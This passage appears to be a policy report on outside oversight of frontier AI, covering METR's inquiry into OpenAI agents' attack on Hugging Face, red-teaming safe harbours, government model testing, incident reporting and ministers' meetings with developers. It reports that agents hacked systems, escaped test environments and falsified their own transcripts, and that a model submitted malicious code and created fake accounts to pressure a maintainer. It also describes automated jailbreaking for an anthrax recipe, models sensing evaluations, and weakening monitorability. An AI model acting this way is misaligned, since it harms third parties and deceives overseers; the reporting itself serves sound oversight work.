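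On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

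The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The team started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a full log of 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, but the log arrived late on the final day. The team reported that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited it back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August.

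The extra visits changed the findings considerably. A later check showed that the first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had picked with a simple keyword search. The team traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity. The team learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a report written after two days would have missed.

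The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how staff had assembled the data. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits, about 400 times the standard grant under Anthropic's researcher programme.

The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, while the team's private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this because they can't see the redacted text.

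There was also much the team could not check. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so nobody could question it or rerun the experiment. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than they could read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several of the model's errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

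Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) records public criticism of the short visits and narrow scope. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the report argued that nobody should call an investigation independent if the company can redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data.

The report's narrow scope seems a bigger limitation than its redactions. It is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, which a regulator would probably want to know first.

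Dependence on the company also affected the writing. Wijk and colleagues say that knowing their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire could face the same pressure if the companies choose them and set their terms.

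### Account bans and safe harbours

Researchers without a contract often have to send a model requests that the company forbids in order to test its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this discourages honest safety research, because a company can close the researcher's account or take legal action for breaking its terms of service. In a talk about the proposal, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that some also feared harming their chances of a job there. Longpre didn't say how many accounts were banned in that part of the talk, and there is no record of researchers who avoid a topic out of fear.

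Anthropic and OpenAI apply their usage policies to researchers who receive credits. Anthropic acts against an organisation when the share of its prompts that break Anthropic's rules passes a threshold. A lab that uses its account only to study jailbreaks could reach that threshold quickly, while a large company that sent the same number of forbidden prompts among millions of ordinary ones might not. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake.

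Anthropic offers two other routes. A researcher who works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and jailbreak specialists can apply to a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. The first route favours people with connections, one of the inequalities Longpre complained about. Bounties also have restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires anyone who reports that hidden text can hijack a user's agent to show that the attack works at least half the time. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would not qualify, although it could matter a great deal for a product with millions of users.

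Longpre and colleagues propose that companies voluntarily adopt a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical one, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains in its version of the proposal. The protection would apply even if the findings embarrassed the company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make such a safe harbour a top priority.

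In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard agreement of this kind, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It is an industry framework rather than a law, so researchers still need the company they are studying to adopt it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that good-faith AI research in the US still has no clear safe harbour under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under the section of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. That section has protections for security research, but they may not apply to someone who bypasses a lock to study other issues, such as bias.

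### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies have to guard against misuse, and a jailbreak researcher's prompts can look just like an attacker's. Even with a safe harbour, someone has to decide who is acting in good faith, and in Anthropic's exemption process the company decides.

The security argument became stronger in August 2026. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) described an accident at Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models. A faulty setup connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. UK AISI had reported a separate incident during its own tests. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and lower safeguards. But the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own evaluation, so keeping models in-house does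 not guarantee safety either. Both cases suggest that tests need better isolation, whoever runs them.

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts in Wijk and colleagues' report. Trade secrets can justify redacting a public document, but they are a weaker reason to withhold evidence from investigators who have agreed to confidentiality. METR uses codenames and restricted teams partly to protect such secrets.

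User logs are harder to share because they contain other people's conversations. Anthropic has built a tool, Clio, that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, so some research is possible without sharing raw chats. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people using Anthropic's app but not businesses using its programming interface. They want companies to give researchers structured access to data on how people use deployed models. They accept that disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits, so they think this access would probably have to come with legal protection.

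## Government testing of models before and after release

The US CAISI and the UK AISI test frontier models with developers' permission. Neither can demand access to a model or block its release. The European Commission gained both powers in August 2026, but in early December it was still preparing its first formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because most of its stages are public. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Anthropic gave the model to UK AISI for safety testing, though no law required it to. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for this purpose, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting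 for dangers lurking in AI*.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that UK AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model to measure what it can do. They have to leave the safeguards on when testing how well those safeguards work. The Indian Express describes one session in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

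UK AISI tested Mythos's ability to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first model to complete every step on its own, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. The institute published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the increased risk of cyberattacks, with advice on what to do.

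Few records connect a test so closely to an official action. But ministers might have sent the same letter without the test, because Anthropic had already warned of the danger.

Developers get a list of flaws to fix. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said that companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back. The public may not learn which company had the problem. For example, The New York Times agreed not to name a chatbot that gave a recipe for anthrax, in an article later republished by The Indian Express.

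The Mythos case can't show whether a bad result would delay a release, because Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model. UK AISI neither approves nor bans models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. A developer could receive an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

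Companies sometimes slow down by choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying by six weeks the next stage of developing its latest model to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The article does not link the delay to a government test.

### What UK AISI publishes

By late 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines the results and makes no policy recommendations. The time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system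 was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

Davies's account is some evidence that the testing contributed to this improvement, but developers also run their own tests and pay outsiders to report flaws. To separate these effects, a researcher would need a dated list of the flaws UK AISI reported and the changes each company made in response.

In December 2026 the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). Developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, so they often use a second model to monitor them. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and can block an action before it does harm. This works only if bad behaviour is visible in what the monitor reads. In May UK AISI had predicted that such oversight would erode unless someone intervened. Taylor and colleagues then tracked the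 properties this oversight relies on during tests of unreleased models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

This study was possible because the institute could test a series of models from different developers before their public release. The institute's post about the report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This casts some doubt on the tests themselves, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

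### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulations "used under the guise of national security". CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers. It was also to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks and look for backdoors in foreign systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Tom's Hardware judges that the institute's core work hardly changed.

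CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, though it didn't specify in the announcement which terms had changed. CAISI says the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They are also meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and keep the government informed about international competition in AI.

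The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes. Many academics who study AI's harms work on other problems, such as bias, so little of the testing would relate to their work.

Government staff from outside CAISI can join an evaluation. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. One agreement can therefore involve several agencies in evaluating a developer's model, and counting CAISI as the only government participant will miss those links.

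If CAISI did all of its 40 or more evaluations between the first agreements and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. The total includes tests before and after release, and some of the models were still unreleased. The total can't be compared directly with UK AISI's count of 30 systems, because one system may go through several evaluations.

The American body that tests models gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to WSOC-TV. UK AISI has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

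CAISI's place in government is also less settled. One director, Collin Burns, lasted four days. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The developers might then negotiate with a different part of government from the one that signed their agreements.

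### The opt-in review under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to create a second route for early testing. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* describes this route as opt-in. The order set a 60-day deadline for agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

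The order asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could presumably take part while allowing much less. The order expressly bars its use to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) quotes a passage requiring the government to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property and to guard against leaks by insiders.

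The NSA runs classified benchmarks as part of the review under Trump's AI cybersecurity order. CAISI had announced agreements on pre-release testing a month earlier, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The classified benchmarks are new, however, and university researchers can't check the scores because they can't see the benchmarks.

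It is unclear how the two routes fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new review to build on CAISI's evaluations because the centre employs so much of the government's technical talent. The White House's August framework may settle the question, but it was still unpublished in September.

Mondaq doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, because a company that stays out could damage its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. This seems right, and the government also has stronger powers, which CAISI's testing agreements do not provide. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users from both models, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

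### The dispute over who tests first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. UK AISI was not one of them, and it missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model for the first time. British officials worried about what IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, calls a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, so it had not lost access to all American models.

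On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

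The request was less of a break with policy than it first appeared, because the June order had already put the US government ahead of "other trusted partners". The request came from the office of Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI, so the same official had a part in both running the American tests and delaying the British ones.

Security is a reason for a government to test a model before others do. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it a head start, and a government may want to repair its own systems before the model spreads. That justifies a short delay, but the reports gave no time limit for the American review. If the review lasted until the launch date, UK AISI could test the model only after customers had it.

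Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. But he said that "trusted relationships" still let it test models representing major advances across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week seeking a leading role for the institute in AI safety, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports.

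The administration relented within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. That month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan didn't name the other models and warned against assuming any arrangement was permanent when Britain relied on "someone else's technology". The institute's later test of Mythos 5.2 is firmer evidence that access to Anthropic's models resumed.

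Little of this information came from a regular public record. Outsiders learned of the missing model from Anthropic's launch announcement, a letter to MPs and press reports. They learned of the American request from unnamed officials. A researcher trying to list the models that UK AISI has tested would probably miss some of them and most of the refusals.

### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act without a developer's consent. The Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can then require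 the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. That month, The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes, if the act covers the model |
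| Can it block a model? | No | No | Yes, in the EU market |
| Testing before release | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement | Powers disputed |
| Main public output | Announcements, some evaluation reports | Research, trend reports, incident reports | No results yet from a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI |

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

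The companies may be able to argue that the act doesn't cover this kind of testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, and some lawyers think the exemption covers such cases.

Parts of the act also support the opposite view. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would have little effect on development risks if it began only at release. The Commission could also argue that a company whose agents break out of its tests has inadequate security for the models it already sells.

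If the exemption applies, the Commission could examine the models on sale in Europe but perhaps not the internal models that caused the problems. CAISI and UK AISI, which have no legal powers, would then see more of the newest models than the Commission, which is the only body that can fine the developers.

### Duties to report incidents

A government can learn about dangerous behaviour without testing a model if companies have to report it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to submit a first report after serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 after a death and 15 after other serious harm.

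Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

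The law also exempts the reports from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which should give researchers an annual count of incidents but not a count for each company.

Federal policy is less clear. On 9 October 2026 Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, but The Straits Times gives no deadline, penalty or legal basis. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes reviewing how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

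Britain has no compulsory system for frontier developers. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter dated 4 September what reporting rules existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the business committee's report listed the lack of mandatory reporting as one of ten gaps in British law.

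Government testers can cause incidents too. In July 2026, models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute published an incident report, tightened its test environment and then studied why the model had behaved this way, while Anthropic did its own analysis. Together they made far more information public than a confidential report to a regulator would have.

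### Trust and dependence

The best argument for voluntary testing is how much developers share. They give CAISI models with reduced safeguards and models that have never gone on sale, and UK AISI has seen new models early enough to publish within days of an announcement. A company under legal orders might supply only what was required and have its lawyers check every answer. UK AISI's openness about its July accident may also have helped it keep developers' trust.

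Testers can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to their conduct. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried about access in 2024 after Politico reported that UK AISI couldn't get some models for testing before release, although developers had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Mythos 5.1 became the MPs' second example of a problem with access.

A tester that depends on developers for access also has a reason to avoid offending them. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships with companies affected what it wrote. Nothing comparable has come to light about UK AISI. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it named Mythos 5 in its account of the July accident. But many of its unwelcome findings are about the industry as a whole, and any single developer can accept those more easily.

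The institute's relations with Parliament have been less smooth. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. MPs on the committee now want the law to guarantee access to models, and would presumably want closer supervision of any body that used that access.

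Whether such a law would work depends partly on where developers are based. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that most of the companies building the leading models are in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help if a company wanted British customers but refused a test. That condition would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, and it could have left the company facing contradictory demands from two governments.

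Burnham has so far relied on persuasion, offering developers independent evaluation by UK AISI and asking them to work with it on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Regulators also need technical staff to use their legal powers. UK AISI can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary, Farrell reports, while the EU's AI Office hires its technology specialists on contracts renewed yearly for up to six years. In April 2026 the office still had no lead scientific adviser, though applications opened in late 2024. Farrell wants Europe to combine British expertise with the EU's enforcement powers. The Commission's investigations will test whether it has enough expertise of its own to question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that only those companies fully understand.

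## Meetings and lobbying

Ordinary meetings between ministers and AI companies leave a more regular record than the dispute over Mythos 5.1 did. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings every quarter, the European Commission publishes many of its officials' meetings within two weeks, and companies in the United States report what they spend on lobbying.

### Disclosure rules

| | United Kingdom | European Commission | United States (federal) |
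|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Government departments | Commissioners, their advisers and Commission managers | Companies and lobbying firms |
| How often | Every quarter | Within two weeks of a meeting | Every quarter |
| What the record contains | Minister or senior official, date, organisation, purpose | Official, date, organisation, subject | Total spending, issues, houses of Congress and agencies contacted |
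| What it leaves out | Informal calls and messages, special advisers, most officials | Staff below management level, social and spontaneous encounters | Dates and number of meetings, officials' names, contacts by people who aren't registered lobbyists |

The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) gives British departments three months after the end of each quarter to publish ministers' official meetings with outside organisations, so a meeting on 1 January may not be published until the end of June. The government now publishes ministers' gifts and hospitality monthly, but Transparency International UK (2026) notes that it still publishes meetings quarterly. Departments met their deadlines for all four quarters of 2025, though Transparency International UK considers those deadlines generous.

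Ministers have to declare a phone call only if it replaces an official meeting or takes the form of one, as the government whip Baroness Anderson confirmed in a March 2026 parliamentary answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). They don't normally have to declare meetings at party conferences, where they are usually acting as politicians. Receptions, speeches and tours count only if the minister had a substantive discussion of government business there. Departments can also omit a meeting if freedom of information law would exempt it from disclosure. The grounds for exemption include national security, policy still in development and commercial interests, all of which could apply to a conversation about an unreleased model.

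The rules cover few of the people around a minister. Special advisers, the political appointees who often speak for ministers, only have to publish their meetings with senior media figures, according to Anderson's January answer on Parallel Parliament. Among civil servants, the releases cover directors general, who are near the top of a department, but only some of the directors below them. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2026) says these are mainly commercial and finance directors. A director responsible for AI policy might therefore meet a developer every week without appearing in any release.

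Britain also has a register of lobbyists, but it covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a developer's own policy staff don't have to join.

Organisations generally have to join the EU's Transparency Register before meeting senior European Commission officials. Commissioners, their personal advisers and directors-general have published their meetings since 2014, and the Commission extended the duty to all its managers in January 2025. The Commission's rules cover more officials than the British rules do, but they do not cover the junior staff who draft guidance and answer companies' technical questions. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists.

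The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires those who lobby to report it. Within 20 days of the end of each quarter, companies report their total lobbying spending, the issues and bills they lobbied on, and which houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. They don't have to say whom they met, when or how many times. The law also exempts some contacts, including testimony to Congress and written comments that an agency puts on the public record. In the executive branch, it covers contacts with White House staff and political appointees but few career civil servants, so a developer's talks with CAISI's technical staff would mostly not count as lobbying.

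### Meetings at the science ministry in 2025

Britain's records are the most useful of the three for comparing developers with researchers, because both appear in the same lists. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the government's work on AI throughout 2025. The counts below come from its four quarterly returns on ministers' meetings and follow these rules:

- A meeting counts once, even if several ministers attended or DSIT listed it twice.
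- A one-to-one meeting has a single outside organisation, however many of its staff came.
- The frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, under any spelling.
- A university meeting counts only if its stated purpose mentions AI.
- Safety organisations are non-profits that mainly study severe risks from AI.
- Signing ceremonies count. Launches, receptions and stage appearances do not.
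- Rows that name a person but no employer do not count.

| One-to-one meetings, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Universities, on AI | Safety organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| April to June | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| July to September | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| October to December | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **3** | **11** | **1** |

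Three companies had a total of 15 one-to-one meetings with ministers, compared with 11 for all universities and one for safety organisations. The companies also attended six larger meetings. Two safety organisations attended larger meetings: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience joined an advisory group on engineering biology in January, and the Centre for the Governance of AI attended a roundtable on jobs in May. METR and Apollo Research are not listed at any of the meetings.

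More than half of the developers' one-to-one meetings took place in the first quarter. In its return for that quarter, DSIT (2025) listed three on 10 February, during the Paris AI summit, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, separately met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In the last quarter the three companies had only one meeting in total, but Kanishka Narayan, who had become AI minister in September, held dozens of meetings, many of them with chip firms, data centre companies and investors.

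None of the 15 developer meetings had AI safety as a stated purpose. The usual subjects were the government's plan for AI growth, public services, infrastructure and possible partnerships, although two entries mention regulation. Only three meetings in the year had a stated purpose that mentioned AI safety, and Narayan held all of them within a month. According to DSIT (2026), they were with the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Stanford University and the Canadian research institute Mila.

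The total depends a good deal on the counting rules. Meta had eight one-to-one meetings, more than any of the three developers in the table, and Microsoft had five. Google had three under its own name or those of YouTube and Google Cloud. Nine more rows have no organisation name. Two of them mention Google in the purpose, and the other seven are probably Google too, because most of them appear among meetings with other large technology firms. Adding Meta, Microsoft and Google raises the developers' total from 15 to 31, or to 40 if all nine unnamed rows are included. But five of Meta's eight meetings were at least partly about online safety, which mostly concerns harmful content on social media.

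Dropping the AI requirement would have the opposite effect. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, met the University of Oxford alone five times in the first quarter, but only one meeting was about AI models. The other four were about health data, company spinouts and growth in the Oxford area.

Four more meetings were with academics whose employers DSIT did not list. Narayan discussed frontier research with Jakob Foerster and Tim Rocktäschel twice in late 2025. At the time, Rocktäschel worked for both Google DeepMind and University College London, so a meeting with him could count as contact with a developer, a university or both. Dual appointments cause the same problem in counts of joint papers.

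The Guardian reportedly counted 639 ministerial meetings with technology firms over two years, or about 27 a month, while DSIT's one-to-one meetings with the three developers averaged little more than one a month. Most technology firms don't train frontier models, and even DSIT's lists include many meetings with phone networks, broadband companies and quantum computer makers. So the Guardian's count is better evidence of the technology industry's general access to ministers than of contact over frontier AI.

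Reading the rows gives a more reliable count than a keyword search. DSIT spelled OpenAI as "Open AI" throughout its April to June return, so a search for "OpenAI" finds nothing there. One meeting in that return is dated 2023, and the next return lists four of telecoms minister Chris Bryant's meetings twice.

Later years will be harder to compare. DSIT's return for January to March 2026 is dated 3 July on the government's data portal, and later that month Andy Burnham's government broke up the ministry. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and UK AISI went to the Cabinet Office, online safety and telecoms to the culture department, and science to an enlarged business department. To continue the series, researchers will have to combine returns from at least three departments, and a fall in any one department's figures may only reflect the reorganisation.

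### Behind the one-line entries

Freedom of information requests can show how much a meeting entry leaves out. DSIT described Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 6 January 2025 as part of a series about the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and their 21 March meeting as covering regulation, public services and partnerships. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) used redacted documents to report that Anthropic had asked to meet both Kyle and the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The company's discussions with Kyle covered the energy needs of AI and the future of international AI summits. In one meeting, Kyle also explained why the government had renamed the AI Safety Institute.

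So at least one developer meeting touched on a change to the government's main AI safety body, although none of the official purposes mention safety. The documents also show who asked for a meeting, which the returns never do. This is useful because a minister who seeks a company's advice has a different relationship with it from one who agrees to hear its request.

Some entries are too vague to classify. The Cabinet Office tells departments to avoid descriptions such as "introductory meeting". But after Liz Kendall became technology secretary in September 2025, DSIT recorded ten of her conversations as introductory calls following a reshuffle. It also described Kyle's July meeting with Anthropic as "Meeting to discuss AI."

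Under the same guidance, departments should name organisations rather than their representatives, except for senior media figures. DSIT's first return for 2025 broke this rule by naming Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. This made it more useful than later returns, in which readers can't tell whether a meeting was with a chief executive or a regional policy manager.

Officials may meet companies more often than ministers do. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported, based on disclosures, that senior DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company. They also met Anthropic in December about using AI agents in public services. But the descriptions in officials' returns can be even less informative. DSIT recorded one official's meeting with City University in January 2025 as a "General Catch up" and a meeting with a Cambridge laboratory that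 October as a "Regular update meeting". These descriptions do suggest a continuing relationship, which may not be clear from a list of dates.

The rules may soon change. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a British standards watchdog, reported on lobbying at the prime minister's request (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). The request followed the sacking of Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review*, the commission wants departments to disclose meetings monthly, give more detail on their purpose, and include all meetings held by special advisers.

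*Transparency changes* (Macpherson, 2026) reports that the commission also wants lobbyists to disclose contact through informal channels, including WhatsApp and casual meetings at party conferences. Doug Chalmers, who leads the commission, said full openness would require a new law, and in late August the changes were still only proposals. If Parliament adopts them, the number of recorded contacts will jump even if companies lobby no more than before, so researchers will have to treat the old and new figures as separate series.

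One change reduced openness. That summer Parliament removed the names of MPs' staff from its public register to protect them from threats and abuse. Journalists had used the register to discover that an employee of the bank HSBC was working for a senior MP on secondment. Macpherson notes that such links are now harder to find.

### The May 2025 roundtable as a network

A researcher might also want to know which companies and researchers meet each other when they see ministers. On 15 May 2025, Kyle and Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, held a roundtable on AI and the labour market. DSIT listed 11 organisations:

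- **Companies:** Google DeepMind, Klarna and McKinsey
- **Research and policy bodies:** the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, the British Academy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for the Future of Work and the Tony Blair Institute
- **Others:** the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Financial Times

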